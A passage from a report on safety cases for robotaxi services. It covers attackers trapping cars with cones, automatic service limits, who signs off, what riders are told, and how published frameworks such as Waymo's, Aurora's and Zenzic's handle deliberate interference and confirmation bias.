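| Trappings with a rider aboard, last 30 days | What the service does |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | Runs in full |
| 12 to 23 | Stops carrying riders on the streets and at the hours where most trappings happened |
| 24 or more, or any injury to a rider | Carries riders only where a crew can free a car within two minutes |
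| Any serious injury, or ten occupied cars trapped at once | Takes no new riders anywhere |

The smaller services need their own evidence in advance. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle engineering company, expects automated vehicles to have several definitions of their operating domain, which the maker can combine when a part fails or the weather turns bad. The same approach would work for attacks.

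Waymo has similar controls but relies on people to decide when to use them. According to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), when the company approves new software it sets a maximum mileage for the fleet and divides it among cities, and a monitoring team can recommend suspending all or part of the service. In its filing with California, Waymo also reserves the right to change the areas and hours in which its cars run. An automatic limit commits the company in advance, so nobody has to decide on a busy Saturday night whether to give up the fares.

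But a fixed limit also gives attackers a way to force robotaxis out of a neighbourhood. A group that wants them gone would learn that twelve trappings are enough, and it might trap cars it would otherwise have left alone. Keeping the limit secret isn't a good answer, since riders and regulators need to know it.

A better answer is to let the operator keep a district open if it stations crews there who can free a car in two minutes. The group could then cost the operator money but not get rid of the cars. By the invented calculation, riders would also be safer than if the district closed, because after a closure some attackers would follow the cars elsewhere. But if half the violence starts immediately, the crews achieve much less, and closing the district becomes safer for the riders there.

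### Who signs and what riders are told

According to Favarò and colleagues, each safety method at Waymo has a responsible expert who reports to a committee of senior leaders. The committee recommends whether to approve a release, and a Safety Board makes the decision and is accountable for it.

The invented operator copies this structure, except that the chair of its safety board signs by name. By signing, the chair accepts up to 0.25 violent events a month for six months. The signature lapses early if the count passes 12, if new software changes how the cars respond to cones, or if somebody publishes a better way to trap them. The head of ride operations may reduce the service at any time but can't restore it without a new signature. An outside reviewer adds any objections, whether or not the law requires an outside review.

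The chair also signs a list of what the five claims leave uncovered:

- A lone attacker may set fire to an occupied car.
- A rider may meet violence before the count reaches 12.
- In a large coordinated attack, some riders will wait for an assistant.
- A trapped car may delay an ambulance.

Riders get a shorter version before their first booking. It tells them that someone may block the car on purpose, that the car may be unable to leave, and that staff will answer within 20 seconds but can't promise to free it. It advises them to stay inside with the doors locked unless they see smoke or fire, and explains how to open the door from the inside. The safety video that Waymo plays at the start of each rider's first trip would be a good place to repeat this.

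Once a district has had six trappings in 30 days, half the limit, the app warns people booking a ride there before they pay. The warning does not protect the patient in the ambulance, who is protected only by the choice of streets and the speed of release.

### What published frameworks ask about attackers

None of the frameworks that companies and researchers have published was written for this failure, but each covers part of it.

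*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sets out Waymo's top goal, the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo (2023) summarised the approach as an assessment of hazards in the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the running of the service. The 2025 paper turns this into twelve criteria for approving a release.

Only the cybersecurity criterion mentions attackers. Under it, staff assess how difficult an attack would be and how much harm it would do, and "may" also assess how likely anyone is to try. In the worked case, almost everything depends on that likelihood. A car stuck behind cones would probably fall under another criterion, for improper stops and strandings, which compares their rate and duration with targets. The concerns listed there are high-speed roads, delays to other vehicles, cars that staff have to retrieve, and collisions,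 but not a rider's danger from someone outside the car.

Favarò and colleagues leave their numerical targets out of the paper, arguing that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. Outsiders therefore can't compare the invented limit of 12 with Waymo's own.

Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, comes closest in its wording. One of its five main claims, labelled "Resilient", is that the vehicle is acceptably safe "in case of reasonably foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events". Its explanation of the principle includes malicious actors and "intentional misuse and abuse", which would cover somebody using a cone to stop a vehicle. Aurora's safety case for driverless lorries run by customers contains about 550 claims, and the company assigns each one to a team that must produce the evidence.

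Aurora explains that its system can withstand such abuse. A lorry stopped among cones arguably does so if it stays locked and undamaged, since there may be nobody inside to frighten. A robotaxi operator making the same claim would also have to state how long a rider may be kept waiting.

Wagner and Carlan's Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework has three main parts, on the organisation, the engineering and the operation of the vehicle. They acknowledge that it does not yet consider security, and they plan to add a cybersecurity argument based on ISO/SAE 21434. That standard is poorly suited to interference with a traffic cone. The framework's indicators make it much more useful for the fourth and fifth claims.

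Adelard, the London safety firm, published templates by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) for systems that use machine learning. The templates cover requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a sensor and later changes to the system. There is no separate template for attackers, but the templates have a place to record doubts, called defeaters. A defeater either contradicts a claim or removes a reason for believing it. Suppose the operator claims that its windows last ten minutes. A test in which one broke after four minutes would contradict the claim, while learning that the testers used only new, unscratched glass would weaken the evidence for it. A doubt such as "ten people may do this on the same night" can be attached to the third claim and stay there until somebody answers it.

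Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework* (2021), British guidance for trials, deals with attackers most directly. It divides the work into an operational safety case, a system safety case and a security case. The security case identifies what needs protecting, who or what threatens it and which controls apply, and checks whether the controls work. According to Wagner and Carlan, it covers physical access as well as electronic attacks. But Zenzic limits the guidance to research trials and warns against using it to justify a full commercial service.

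### Confirmation bias

The company that wants to run the service also writes its safety case, and people who set out to show that something is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, calling the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* cites his finding that such documents had created a "culture of paper safety".

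Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, lists confirmation bias among their main problems. Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult or even impossible to write a safety case free of this bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some other criticisms, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but they consider the one about confirmation bias credible.

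In the worked case, an operator that wants a limit of 12 could be biased towards accepting the 2% figure, and one that has already bought its windows could be biased towards a test that they pass. Loba and colleagues' criticism of "wrapping up" applies here too, so the operator should set its limits and pass marks before it sees any results.

Having different people write and check the safety case also helps. According to Favarò and colleagues, certified safety experts who did not develop Waymo's methods write its safety case. The owners of the methods check that it describes them correctly, and another reviewer looks for bias, but all of these people work for Waymo. Wagner and Carlan go further and invite anyone to send them objections to their framework.

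Quantifying confidence in the whole case is a less promising remedy. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of the proposed methods would give trustworthy results in practice, and Bloomfield and colleagues regard such calculations as a research topic.

Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case, which is an attempt to prove the claim false. For this service, its author would argue that a rider can be seriously hurt on an ordinary night. The author could choose a night when someone attacks the car with a hammer at 3 a.m., the rider has never seen the safety video, and the crew is among the 5% that take longer than ten minutes. If the windows last eleven minutes and the crew needs fifteen, the rider spends four minutes with a broken window and nobody there to help, even though the first two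 claims are true as written. The operator would have to bring the crew closer, fit stronger glass or stop carrying riders there at that hour before the chair could reasonably sign.
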